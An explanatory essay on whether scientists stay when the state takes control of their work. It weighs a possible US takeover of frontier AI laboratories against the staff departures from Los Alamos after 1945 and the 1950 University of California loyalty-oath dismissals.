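# Whether scientists stay when the state takes control of their work

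## What state control of research means, and how staff losses are measured

Governments have often taken over, classified or closely directed scientific work that they thought important to national power. State control of research ranges from binding conditions in a contract to full ownership. Every form depends on people who know how to do the research, and some of them may leave. In 2026 the question is whether researchers at a frontier AI laboratory would stay if the US government took it over. These laboratories are the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

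People who expect scientists to leave base their argument on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never write down. A government can seize chips, buildings and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but not a researcher's sense of why last month's training run failed. Drawing on a few years of technical work inside a frontier AI laboratory, jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the state can install a friendly management but cannot make researchers stay or try their best. In early 2025, a venture capitalist similarly argued in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that the loss of staff could kill an AI laboratory, because so few people can do the work.

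jhallard expects a smaller and slower loss of staff than the popular prediction of a walkout. In the essay's scenario, whose details are invented, three or four important people resign within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Their teams reorganize, the company slows down, and its shares lose value. Then the people who came for the money start looking for other jobs too.

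The opposite answer is that the mission, the computing hardware and the lack of anywhere comparable to go would keep people from leaving. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumes something like this in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, but offers little evidence for it. He forecasts a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to match people across most intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. A core team of "a few hundred researchers" would move to a secure location. He writes of a "duty to serve" and gives no estimate of how many would refuse. His scenario also has the leading laboratories merging and the core team accepting "reduced freedom to leave", so some researchers would stay because they had few alternatives.

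### Degrees of control

Nationalization, the transfer of a company or its assets to government ownership, is the most complete form of state control. The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, describes control escalating from visibility to conditional permission to operational integration, with seizure as a last resort. Contract conditions are among the mildest forms, since a government that is a large customer can direct work without new legal power.

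| Degree | What the government does | Likely change for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Contract conditions | Sets the terms on which it buys and uses models | Some staff see their work go to uses they oppose |
| Visibility | Requires reports, safety tests and disclosure of large computing clusters | More paperwork |
| Permission | Decides which models the company may release, and to whom | Officials can delay or alter a finished model |
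| Operational integration | Brings classified projects, secure sites and its own priorities into the company | Vetting and secrecy, and exclusion for many foreign nationals |
| Ownership | Takes over the company and appoints its management | A new employer, and perhaps no more pay in company shares |

State ownership of a company and state direction of its work do not always increase together. The federal government holds about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, one of 41 companies in which it has acquired stakes during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A minority stake like that need not change an engineer's daily work at all, whereas that work changes considerably when a fully private company starts requiring a security clearance (a government's permission to see classified information) for its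 best projects.

Aschenbrenner means operational integration, which he says need not be literal nationalization. He compares the project to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or to a joint venture of cloud providers, laboratories and government. jhallard's scenario begins with a contract dispute and escalates through access, direction and control. The first resignations come at the direction stage, when the government forces the company to strip a model of its refusals, well before the government owns anything. The two writers therefore make conflicting forecasts about much the same kind of control, and neither forecast depends on a formal change of ownership.

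### The American debate in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models moved nationalization from speculation into ordinary political talk. Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk on February 27. Industry leaders were soon discussing nationalization in public, as Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported. Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, warned that companies which threatened white-collar jobs and snubbed the military were inviting nationalization. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it "might be better" if AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

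By summer, discussion was mostly about the government owning shares in AI companies. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial public ownership, and that Sanders wanted the government to hold 50% of the large AI companies. In July, Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*). On October 1, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Trump, when asked about stakes in the two companies, told TIME "I might".

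Several writers have called for full nationalization of AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) support it only if investors reject the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not hold.

Adam Thierer rejects all of it in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets discover which ideas work by constantly trying them, and that a government co-owner would end up choosing the firms, the technical approaches and the acceptable uses. He would address the risks with broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation. Thierer uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing. The more common meaning,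 which matters more for staff, is growing government direction of a company that stays in private hands.

Nationalization in that second sense may have begun. The Cairo Review's analysis says the United States is "not close to formal nationalization" but that soft nationalization is already underway. It cites a June executive order that created a voluntary 30-day process for the government to see new models before release, and a restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model that the government directed. A takeover would raise hard questions of compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law, and officials can get much of what they want without one. The main counterargument is that legal obstacles matter less as fear rises. jhallard simply assumes that a sufficiently motivated government will rewrite the rules, and the Cairo Review's analysis lists events that could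 lead the government to take more control, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a major training run that regulators learn about too late.

Congress seems unlikely to force a state takeover of AI research soon. The measures under discussion after the November elections were regulatory, covering security for model weights, export controls, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be hard to reach at present levels of concern.

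### The decision to leave

A researcher deciding whether to go is making a comparison, and it can be written as a rough inequality. The person leaves when

*(pay + purpose + freedom + colleagues) elsewhere − cost of moving > (pay + purpose + freedom + colleagues) here.*

Everyone weighs these terms differently. For AI researchers, the terms also include compute, the hardware and running time used to train and operate models, because many of them cannot work without it. Past moves from universities to business suggest how strongly pay and compute attract researchers. A study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, summarized by its authors in bb.lv's *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (2026), links published papers to Census Bureau employment records. The share of these researchers working in business rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over the study period, the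 pay gap between business and academia grew fivefold, and large companies could buy hardware that universities could not. Because business offered both better pay and more compute, the shift alone cannot show how many researchers would have moved for just one of them. This makes the findings hard to apply to a government laboratory, which might well offer worse pay but better hardware.

State control can affect every term. Freedom almost certainly falls. Purpose could rise or fall, since a researcher who believes the country is in danger may find the work more worthwhile, while one who joined to keep AI out of weapons may find it intolerable. Pay matters less than it seems to, at least for top researchers. jhallard reports that a surprising share of core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so cutting or raising their pay may not change whether they stay.

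State control also affects the alternatives scientists have if they leave. If the government takes over one laboratory, its rivals are still hiring, and California's lack of non-compete agreements makes moving easy. If it takes over all of them, the best remaining offers may be abroad, in a university or in another field. Legal barriers make moving harder still. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could stop a whole company from relocating. A forecast of mass resignations at one nationalized company therefore does not apply to a merged national project.

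The influence of colleagues differs from the other factors in a decision to leave because each departure changes it for everyone who remains. Suppose that in a team of ten, one person will resign whatever happens, the second will resign once one colleague has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on. All ten leave. If the second person would instead wait for three departures, only the first person leaves. The two teams' opinions are so similar that they would look alike in a survey, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions that most staff will leave or that most will stay.

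Scientists can also object without leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a worsening organization, exit (leaving) and voice (protesting from inside). Voice carries more weight when management believes that exit could follow. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes both responses at AI companies. More than 1,000 employees backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over its safety practices, and several colleagues endorsed his concerns while keeping their jobs. Curi attributes the employees' influence to their scarcity, with pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reaching hundreds of millions of dollars.

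Secrecy would weaken researchers' voice, since people doing classified work cannot freely publish their complaints. Some would then leave, and others would stay but do less. Before anyone resigns, jhallard expects staff to work fewer late nights, communicate more slowly and formally, and write memos to protect themselves. Counting departures would not measure this loss of effort.

jhallard also thinks that staff leverage may be shrinking. As laboratories automate their own research, power moves toward a small group of executives, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. Nobody knows how far that will go. It does mean that the same number of resignations could hurt a laboratory less in a few years than it would now.

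### Counting departures

The attrition rate is the share of a workforce that leaves in a year. Retention is the share of a given group still employed after a stated period. Small differences in yearly attrition compound into large differences in retention. If a group starts with 1,000 people and 5% of those remaining leave each year, 950 are left after one year and about 774 (1,000 × 0.95⁵) after five. At 15% a year, about 444 (1,000 × 0.85⁵) are left after five years.

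That calculation gives everyone the same chance of leaving, which is rarely true. If the laboratory refills every post, 800 of the original staff never leave, and the other 200 posts lose three-quarters of their occupants each year, then 150 people leave annually and attrition is again 15%. Yet about 800 of the original 1,000 are still there after five years. The yearly rate alone does not show this difference, which matters enormously for research that depends on tacit knowledge.

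Measured staff losses also depend on which departures are counted. Total attrition includes retirements, layoffs, dismissals and expired contracts, while voluntary attrition covers only people who chose to leave. Voluntary attrition can miss real effects of state control, even though it seems like the natural measure of objection to it. For example, a researcher who loses a job after failing a security check has not resigned, but state control still caused the loss. It is safest to report each kind of departure separately.

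An overall attrition rate can hide the loss of a few essential staff. The Brookings commentary repeats one accomplished technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The estimate is a secondhand guess, and the commentary notes that the number had since grown, but the problem exists for any small group. If a company of 5,000 depends on 100 such people and 20 of them resign, its attrition rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is too little to notice in the annual figure.

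Attrition figures leave out people who never join. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine in early 2025, soon after the US government began terminating and freezing research grants. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they recalled feeling six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. These are stated preferences (what people say they would do), which may be quite different from revealed preferences (what they are later observed to do). According to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), the researchers asked each question twice, about the present and about six months earlier, and acknowledged that relying on memory was a weakness. Only about 7%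 of the more than 13,000 people they contacted appear in the results, and those who were most upset may have been more likely to answer.

Early departures and refusals can make a state-controlled laboratory look stable. If everyone who dislikes secrecy turns the job down or leaves in the first year, later attrition will be low among those who remain, but that low rate is weak evidence of how the original staff reacted to the change.

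The hardest part of measuring staff losses is estimating how many people would have left without state control. Suppose that a laboratory of 1,000 people loses 15% of its remaining staff each year after a takeover. After five years, about 556 have left. If a similar laboratory outside government control loses 12% a year, about 472 of its own 1,000 have left. The best estimate is then that state control caused 84 of the 556 departures, provided that the two laboratories would otherwise have had the same turnover. Comparing their turnover before the takeover gives a partial check on that assumption.

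A good comparison group is difficult to find. Rivals may raise their offers to attract the controlled laboratory's staff, and those offers may also make staff at other laboratories more likely to leave. When a government takes over a whole field, every laboratory in it is affected. The only comparisons left are with the same laboratories' earlier departure rates or with the rates among workers with similar skills in another field, and those rates also change for unrelated reasons, such as the end of a war or a boom in private pay.

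## Los Alamos from recruitment to the postwar departures, 1943–1947

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed and built the first atomic bombs for the Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime nuclear program. State control there was nearly total. The Army owned the site, guarded the gates and ran the town, although the University of California employed the civilian staff under contract. After the war nearly two out of three employees left, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Most of these departures have explanations other than government control.

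### The dispute over a military laboratory

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, first planned a military laboratory whose scientists would serve as commissioned officers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he chose as director, accepted the reasoning but feared that a military chain of command would be poorly suited to scientific decisions. The plan met resistance when Oppenheimer tried to recruit two physicists, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, from the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Neither thought a military environment was good for research, according to *Establishing Los Alamos*, an Energy Department history.

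At Oppenheimer's request, Groves and his technical adviser, the chemist James Conant, put the terms for the laboratory in writing in February 1943. It would stay civilian through 1943. When the work turned to assembling bombs, the Army would take over the laboratory and the scientists could take commissions. Oppenheimer would direct all the science, while the Army maintained the post and provided security. Bacher came, but promised to resign as soon as the laboratory became military. Rabi never moved to Los Alamos, though he became a valued consultant.

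The Army never militarized the laboratory. It is hard to know how much Bacher's promise mattered, because the civilian arrangement worked better than Groves had expected and he had little reason to change it.

Many recruits also opposed compartmentalization, the military practice of telling people only what their own job requires. Groves let them talk freely inside the laboratory, and in return they accepted strict isolation from everyone outside it. He also made Oppenheimer, a civilian, responsible for security policy. The scientists therefore objected mainly to rank and to restrictions on talking to each other, but accepted government ownership, secrecy and a fence.

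### Volunteers and soldiers

*The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that many of the British and American physicists joined Los Alamos to oppose Nazi Germany, and that many of the Jewish scientists had an especially strong reason to do so. The scientific problem also attracted people. For scientists, interest in the work largely made up for the isolation, but technicians and office staff were much harder to recruit.

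Colleagues mattered as well. Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 traveling the country to recruit, and often brought in whole research groups with their equipment. A Princeton group arrived with Harvard's cyclotron, and a Wisconsin group with two particle accelerators. Scientists who joined this way kept the same collaborators and much the same tools. Many recruits were also on leave from universities, so they had positions to return to.

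The Army supplied the rest of the technical staff from its own ranks. It formed the Special Engineer Detachment in May 1943 to send soldiers with technical training to the project's sites. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, nearly 475 had reached Los Alamos by the end of that year, most of them mechanical, electrical or chemical engineers. By September 1945 there were more than 1,800, according to Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge. *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official history, puts the number at about 1,600.

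The soldiers on the Los Alamos staff lived in barracks and could not resign. Some civilians were not entirely free to leave either, because young men's draft deferments depended on essential work. Low wartime attrition at Los Alamos is therefore poor evidence that its staff were content.

### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who arrived in early 1944 with the British team, is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos during the war on grounds of conscience. He later said he had worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union but let him go that December. He had to keep his reasons from his colleagues, who heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

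His silence made his resignation much less likely to prompt others, and secrecy let the project lose him without an argument about why he left.

Germany's surrender in May 1945 gave every scientist at Los Alamos the same reason to leave that Rotblat had acted on, but there was no walkout. The best-known protests came from the project's laboratory in Chicago, where scientists tried to change the policy from inside. James Franck was the main author of a June report against using the bomb on Japan without warning, and in July Leó Szilárd and about seventy others signed a protest.

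### Counting the exodus

The usual staff figures, 3,000 at the wartime peak and nearing a low of 1,000 by October 1945, come from the laboratory's own history, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *After Trinity*. The October date is almost certainly wrong, because on October 1 Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval reserve officer who was about to succeed Oppenheimer, told senior staff that the laboratory still had about 3,000 people in technical work.

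Later figures suggest that the staff fell to a low of about 1,200 in 1946. Carson Mark, who went on to run the theoretical division, recalled in the laboratory's magazine, Los Alamos Science (1983), that the staff had shrunk by a factor of two or perhaps three by the end of 1945. In a statement reprinted in the magazine, Bradbury put the staff at 1,200 in 1946. Truslow and Smith report that a bomb test that year occupied about 150 people, or roughly one-eighth of the staff, which also implies a total of about 1,200.

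The fall in staff from 3,000 to 1,200 was a net loss of 1,800 people, but it does not show how many were scientists who chose to leave. Truslow and Smith list replacing about 1,600 enlisted men as one of the personnel office's three main problems. If all 1,600 went home, the departure of only 200 of the other 1,400 staff would account for the rest of the decline.

But some soldiers stayed on as civilians. The machine shops had at most 120 soldiers, about 30 of whom took civilian jobs there after discharge. If a quarter of all the soldiers stayed, 400 stayed and 1,200 left. The 1,200 people still at the laboratory would then include those 400 and at most 800 of the original 1,400 civilians, so at least 600 civilians, or 43%, would have left. The true number would be higher, because new hires held some of the remaining jobs.

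The split between soldiers and civilians is also uncertain. Y-12 says that 42% of the Los Alamos workforce was in uniform at the height of the war effort, which would mean 1,260 soldiers out of 3,000. The same calculation gives at least 855 departures among 1,740 civilians, or 49%. So a reasonable estimate is that about half the civilians left, perhaps more, and that discharged soldiers made up between half and two-thirds of the net loss.

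Not all of the civilians left by choice, and Bradbury had planned much of the "mass exodus" from the start. He wanted a much smaller laboratory, mainly because of housing. He had about 488 family homes and assumed that a quarter of the wives living in them might work, which gave him room for about 600 employees. Another 500 or so single people could live in dormitories, for a total of about 1,100. On October 1 he told his division leaders to plan for a third of their current activity, and he ordered a cut of roughly one-third in the machine shops.

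The laboratory lost a far larger share of its leaders than of its staff overall. Truslow and Smith list eight men who led the technical divisions at the end of the war, including Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and Bacher. All eight left between November 1, 1945, and February 8, 1946. Bacher left on January 15, although the laboratory had never become military.

### Five kinds of staff

Truslow and Smith divide the staff of September 1945 into five groups, whose reasons for leaving were quite different.

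| Group | Situation in September 1945 | Main reason to go |
|---|---|---|
| Academics on leave | The war had ended just as the academic year began, too late for most to resume teaching at once | Competing offers from universities and industry, often at higher pay |
| Young PhDs | They had spent nearly their whole careers in wartime government laboratories | Uncertainty about which career they wanted, and a wish to see the best offer |
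| Graduate students | They had interrupted their degrees, and many now had families | Fear that having no doctorate would hold them back |
| Technicians and office staff | Some were on leave from other employers, and junior staff often had poor housing | A more normal life, now that patriotic pressure had gone |
| Soldiers and officers | They worked in all the roles above | Getting out of uniform |

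The groups overlap, since a drafted graduate student belongs to two of them, but for most of these people the reason to leave was to resume an ordinary life that the war had interrupted. George Cowan, a radiochemist, left for graduate school in 1946 even though, as he recalled in Los Alamos Science, he had little doubt by then that the laboratory would continue. He returned in 1949.

### Weighing the causes

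The end of the war removed the purpose that had held the laboratory together. Truslow and Smith write that technical work came "practically to a standstill" in the months after victory. Meanwhile, universities were rebuilding their science departments, and physicists had more prestige than ever before. Bradbury later told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency about to take over the laboratory, that most of the senior technical staff had left for academic posts.

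State control of pay made it harder for the laboratory to compete for staff. Wartime wage rules still applied, and the Army's contracting officer had treated the standard pay scale as a maximum, while the laboratory considered it an average. Even after the rules ended, officials took so long to review each proposed raise that it was often too small by the time it took effect.

Uncertainty about future control may have done more damage than the control itself. Congress had not decided who would run atomic research, and Groves put off long-range plans while he waited for a law. In his October talk, Bradbury warned that the law might drive away good people, that the new commission might be badly chosen, or that both might come too late. He also worried about secrecy, saying that many scientists would rather not learn secret things if they could not use that knowledge at a university. This drawback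 of classified work most affects people who intend to return to open research.

Resentment of the Army is the clearest case of state control causing people to leave. Truslow and Smith write that for many residents, the irritation with Army administration and an absentee contractor "could be solved only by leaving Los Alamos". Bradbury told the commission in November 1946 that he did not believe a laboratory under Army operation could keep or attract adequate staff. He was arguing for civilian management, so he may have exaggerated, but the complaint also recurs throughout the official history.

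The water shortage, the most famous grievance, cannot explain why the division leaders left. Water was already short by early January 1946, when Groves promised more tank trucks. In February the pipes froze for weeks, and residents carried water in buckets. By then seven of the eight division leaders had left, and the eighth went on February 8. The shortage more likely led families who were already unhappy to leave sooner.

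Moral doubt certainly caused some of the departures. One senior member of the laboratory wanted to abandon it and leave it as a monument. The physicist Bruno Rossi strongly disapproved of the bombing of Japanese cities and badly wanted to leave, according to *Bruno Rossi and Cosmic Rays* (2011). He then went to MIT and founded a cosmic-ray group. His case shows why the causes are hard to separate, because a man with an attractive university post in view did not have to choose between his conscience and his career. Truslow and Smith give a rough comparison for the senior staff. A number left with strong convictions about classified work and weapons research, but a larger number thought the work should continue and were willing to help with it to some degree.

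None of these accounts includes a count of people's reasons for leaving, but the timing and the testimony both suggest that they left mainly because the war had ended and universities had made them offers. Army administration seems to have been a real but smaller cause.

### What stopped the losses

According to Agnew and Schreiber's *Norris E. Bradbury*, Bradbury took the directorship temporarily, perhaps for six months, and kept it for 25 years. He made little use of appeals to loyalty, telling senior staff in October 1945 that "the argument of duty or patriotism can no longer be used." He offered them research that was interesting in itself, even where its link to weapons was distant, and promised to help people find outside jobs if they wanted them.

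The laboratory first used pay to persuade staff to stay. It waived the wage rules case by case through the autumn of 1945, and on February 1, 1946 it won approval for a new salary scale. Truslow and Smith call this a necessary inducement, but they add that many scientists stayed despite higher offers elsewhere. Some liked the work or thought the country needed it, and others had grown fond of the mountains. Soldiers with good records could get a civilian job and help with an early discharge if they agreed to stay for at least six months.

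In May 1946 Bradbury announced that the laboratory would soon stop paying for departing employees' journeys home. Truslow and Smith give the cutoff as September 1 in one place and September 30 in others, and the accounts support the later date. Travel spending reached $73,500 in September, nearly twice the monthly average, because of a last rush of departures. The deadline made undecided employees choose, and many left. The staff was steadier afterwards partly because the people most likely to leave had already gone.

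Some of those who had delayed were not contributing much. In *Norris Bradbury's Interview Part 2*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, Bradbury recalled that after the summer of 1946 some people were looking for better jobs and "not doing a stroke of work".

Operation Crossroads, the test of two atomic bombs against ships at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, gave the laboratory a definite task, but the work was unpopular. Few scientists cared about the naval questions, and the laboratory had to pay a premium to staff the operation. Crossroads also took about 150 people for almost nine months and nearly halted development in the ordnance engineering division.

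Crossroads is nonetheless good evidence about tacit knowledge. With most of its famous scientists gone, the laboratory produced bombs whose efficiency almost exactly matched that of earlier ones of the same type. This was easier than it sounds because the bombs used the Nagasaki design and nearly all the new division leaders had long experience at Los Alamos. The remaining staff could repeat the laboratory's earlier work, but Bradbury admitted in November that new weapons engineering had not made satisfactory progress.

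The laboratory had planned a multivolume technical record of its wartime work, but many authors were unwilling or unable to finish their parts after they left. By January 1947 only two volumes were complete.

The laboratory recovered some of that knowledge through consultancies. Former staff visited periodically to work on problems that often dated from the war. A conference in August 1946 brought in 57 people from outside the laboratory for six days of technical discussion. Consulting was attractive to physicists with university chairs because it gave them access to the secret work without having to live on the mesa, deal with the Army or work full-time.

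Housing and a settled future mattered more to residents. In January 1946 Groves committed the government to Los Alamos for at least the next few years and promised better water, permanent homes and more recreation. He also began moving routine production elsewhere. OSTI's *Los Alamos After the War* says this was meant to focus the laboratory on developing weapons. Six of the laboratory's senior scientists went further in an August 1946 policy paper, published in Meade's *The Postwar Laboratory* (2016). They proposed dropping all routine production, partly because a broad research program would "attract and hold" the best people.

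The McMahon Act, which President Truman signed that same month, created the Atomic Energy Commission and put atomic energy under civilian control from January 1947. It removed the fear of permanent Army rule and much of the uncertainty about the laboratory's future. But the division leaders had already been gone for six months or more, and Mark recalled that the construction of permanent housing had resolved part of that uncertainty by mid-1946. The act left the government in full ownership but changed which officials were in charge, which the staff cared about a great deal.

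### The return for the hydrogen bomb

The laboratory grew from 1,200 employees in 1946 to 3,000 in 1954. In January 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. That March the laboratory began a six-day week that lasted almost three years, and in November 1952 it tested the first full-scale thermonuclear device. In 1954 many of its scientists petitioned in Oppenheimer's defense.

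Bradbury said that many senior wartime scientists came back as consultants, often for months at a time. Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, returned from Chicago in 1949. Fermi condemned the weapon on moral grounds in an official report that year, yet he worked on its calculations at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950. Bethe refused Teller's invitation at first but agreed to help after the Korean War began. Both Fermi and Bethe kept their university posts.

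The return of some scientists to Los Alamos weakens the claim that state control caused the exodus. The government controlled the laboratory when it was full in 1945, when it was emptying in 1946 and when it was full again in 1954. Because that control hardly changed, it cannot by itself explain such large swings in staffing. The purpose of the work and the alternatives to it did change. Scientists found the isolation and secrecy worth tolerating during the war but pointless in peacetime, and some accepted them again because of the Soviet bomb and the Korean War.

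The scientists also had more say than the formal arrangement suggests. Mark recalled that for the first four or five years, officials in Washington knew so little about the field that they asked for the laboratory's plans or accepted them. Louis Rosen, another veteran, said that the commission's instructions were often "exactly what we told them we would do". Both men had stayed, so they probably remembered the arrangement kindly. Even so, a researcher under full government ownership in 1948 may have had more freedom than one at a private company whose government customer dictates the work.

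The recruitment of 1943 is a closer parallel than the exodus of 1945 to the takeover of a frontier AI laboratory during a perceived emergency. Even so, the parallel is weak in one respect, because the civilians at Los Alamos had chosen to join a government project, several of them after negotiating their terms. Nobody there had joined a private company that the state then took over.

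## American scientists under loyalty investigation, 1949–1955

Most people who left Los Alamos after the war went home or took better jobs. After 1949, American scientists began to lose their posts because officials doubted their loyalty, though many wanted to stay. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and communists won the civil war in China, and the Korean War began in June 1950.

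### The University of California oath

The University of California managed Los Alamos and had its own Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, where some of the work was still classified. In March 1949 the Regents, the university's governing board, adopted a new oath for employees, who already had to swear to support the federal and state constitutions. The April 1950 version also required them to state that they did not belong to the Communist Party or any other group that advocated overthrowing the government by force. According to Jackson's *Panofsky Agonistes* (2008), the university's president had proposed the oath, supposedly to head off a state law.

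The Regents had banned communists from the staff since 1940, and most professors accepted the ban. Those who refused to sign argued that a political test in an annual contract would end tenure. The dispute gradually became a struggle over who governed the university. According to an essay from the UC Irvine School of Humanities, one Regent who voted for dismissals said no Regent had ever accused a professor of being a communist.

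In June 1950 the Regents voted to dismiss 157 employees, some of them academics, but kept another 62 faculty members who had not signed. In August they reversed themselves by 12 votes to 10 and gave those who still had not signed ten days to sign. They eventually fired 31 faculty members.

A faculty group's own tabulation, which TIME reported the following year, listed 26 people fired, fewer than the usual figure of 31, along with 37 who resigned and 47 scholars elsewhere who declined invitations to teach or lecture. On those figures, the university lost 63 people and failed to attract another 47. A count of dismissals would leave out 84 of these 110 cases, and an attrition rate would leave out the 47 who declined, or 43%. The comparison is rough, since some of the 47 had turned down only a lecture. The Modern Language Association also advised its 6,000 members not to take posts at the university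 until tenure conditions improved, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Modern Language Group Objects To Tenure Status at California*.

Many of the 31 wanted their jobs back. Twenty of them sued the Regents, and the state's Supreme Court ruled for them in October 1952. Some returned, including David Saxon, a physicist at the Los Angeles campus who became president of the whole university in 1975. They sued partly on principle and for back pay, so the lawsuit does not prove that all twenty would have come back.

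### The physicists who left Berkeley

Six members of Berkeley's physics department left between June 1950 and June 1951, including all four of its theorists.

| Physicist | Post | Departure | Part the oath played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard Wilcox | Instructor | Resigned, June 1950 | Resigned on principle |
| Geoffrey Chew | Assistant professor | Resigned, June 1950 | Resigned on principle |
| Harold Lewis | Assistant professor | Fired, summer 1950 | Refused to sign |
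| Gian Carlo Wick | Professor | Fired, summer 1950 | Refused to sign |
| Wolfgang Panofsky | Associate professor | Resigned, effective June 1951 | Signed, then objected to the Regents' actions |
| Robert Serber | Professor | Resigned by June 1951 | Signed; historians disagree about the rest |

Jackson attributed all six departures to the oath, but this is doubtful in Serber's case. Crease (2009), in *Berkeley loyalty oath tested politics, fear—not loyalty*, objected that the deciding factor was a rift between Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory. Jackson (2009) replied in the same exchange of letters that the oath was still a significant factor, and pointed out that Crease himself had described Serber's unhappiness at losing colleagues. Both accounts could easily be right, in which case the dismissals helped drive Serber out even though he had signed the oath.

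Panofsky's case is the best documented, because his letters to his parents survive. In the spring of 1950 he turned down Columbia and Harvard, and that July he explained that he was too involved with his experiments to go. He had also thought he could do more for pure physics by staying at Berkeley than by getting angry and leaving. After the Regents voted for dismissals, he told the laboratory he was considering resigning. Lawrence took him to hear the other side from John Neylan, the Regent who led the campaign against the non-signers, and Neylan lectured him for two hours. The visit failed to persuade him, and by September he was looking for another job.

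Wolfgang Panofsky chose Stanford over offers from Harvard, Columbia, Rochester and Birmingham, mainly because it was building a linear accelerator for high-energy electrons. His Berkeley mentor, Luis Alvarez, told him he would fade away there. He went on to found the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, where research led to three Nobel Prizes. His departure was a serious loss for Berkeley, but the country lost little or nothing because he had only moved across San Francisco Bay.

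Panofsky's mother complained that physicists were bound to their machines like Ixion to his wheel, and the Berkeley departures fit her complaint fairly well. All four theorists left, but only two experimenters did, and one of those two had another large machine to go to. The sample is tiny, and two of the theorists had no choice, but it suggests that people who need expensive equipment will put up with more from whoever owns it. That would apply to AI researchers who need large amounts of compute.

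Scientists could also face suspicion from prospective employers. Greyber (2009), who was then a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that his department had hired Wick but the trustees overruled the appointment because Wick had refused the oath. Wick found a post at Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh in 1951. Scientists who expected such treatment had a strong reason to sign the oath and stay, whatever they thought of it.

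### The same oath at Los Alamos

Because the university managed Los Alamos, staff there had to sign the oath too, and almost all of them did. In a letter to Physics Today (2009), the physicist Kenneth Ford recalled that the requirement "created hardly a ripple" and that only two of some 3,000 people declined. Ford was one of them. Bradbury, still the director, told Ford that he shared his misgivings but would have to dismiss him. Ford then signed because he wanted to work with John Wheeler, his doctoral adviser. The other, John Manley, left for the University of Washington. Decades later, Manley's widow told Ford that her husband had accepted that job before he refused to sign, so the oath may not have caused anyone to leave Los Alamos.

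Ford was writing from memory almost sixty years later, and his figure of 3,000 fits the laboratory's size in 1954 better than in 1950. Even so, the contrast with Berkeley is large. The people at Los Alamos had already accepted background checks and secrecy, and those who most disliked such conditions had probably left in 1946 or never come. They also had less opportunity to resist. At Berkeley, faculty committees heard the non-signers' reasons and recommended keeping most of them, which for a while made it seem possible to refuse and keep one's job. Jackson suggested that the lack of such a compromise at Los Alamos might explain the harsh policy there.

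### Oppenheimer's clearance

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the security clearance of Oppenheimer, a leading government adviser on nuclear weapons. The charges covered his communist associations before and during the war, his lies to investigators to protect a friend, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board called him loyal but recommended, two to one, that he lose his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, on June 29, 1954, as Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) recounts.

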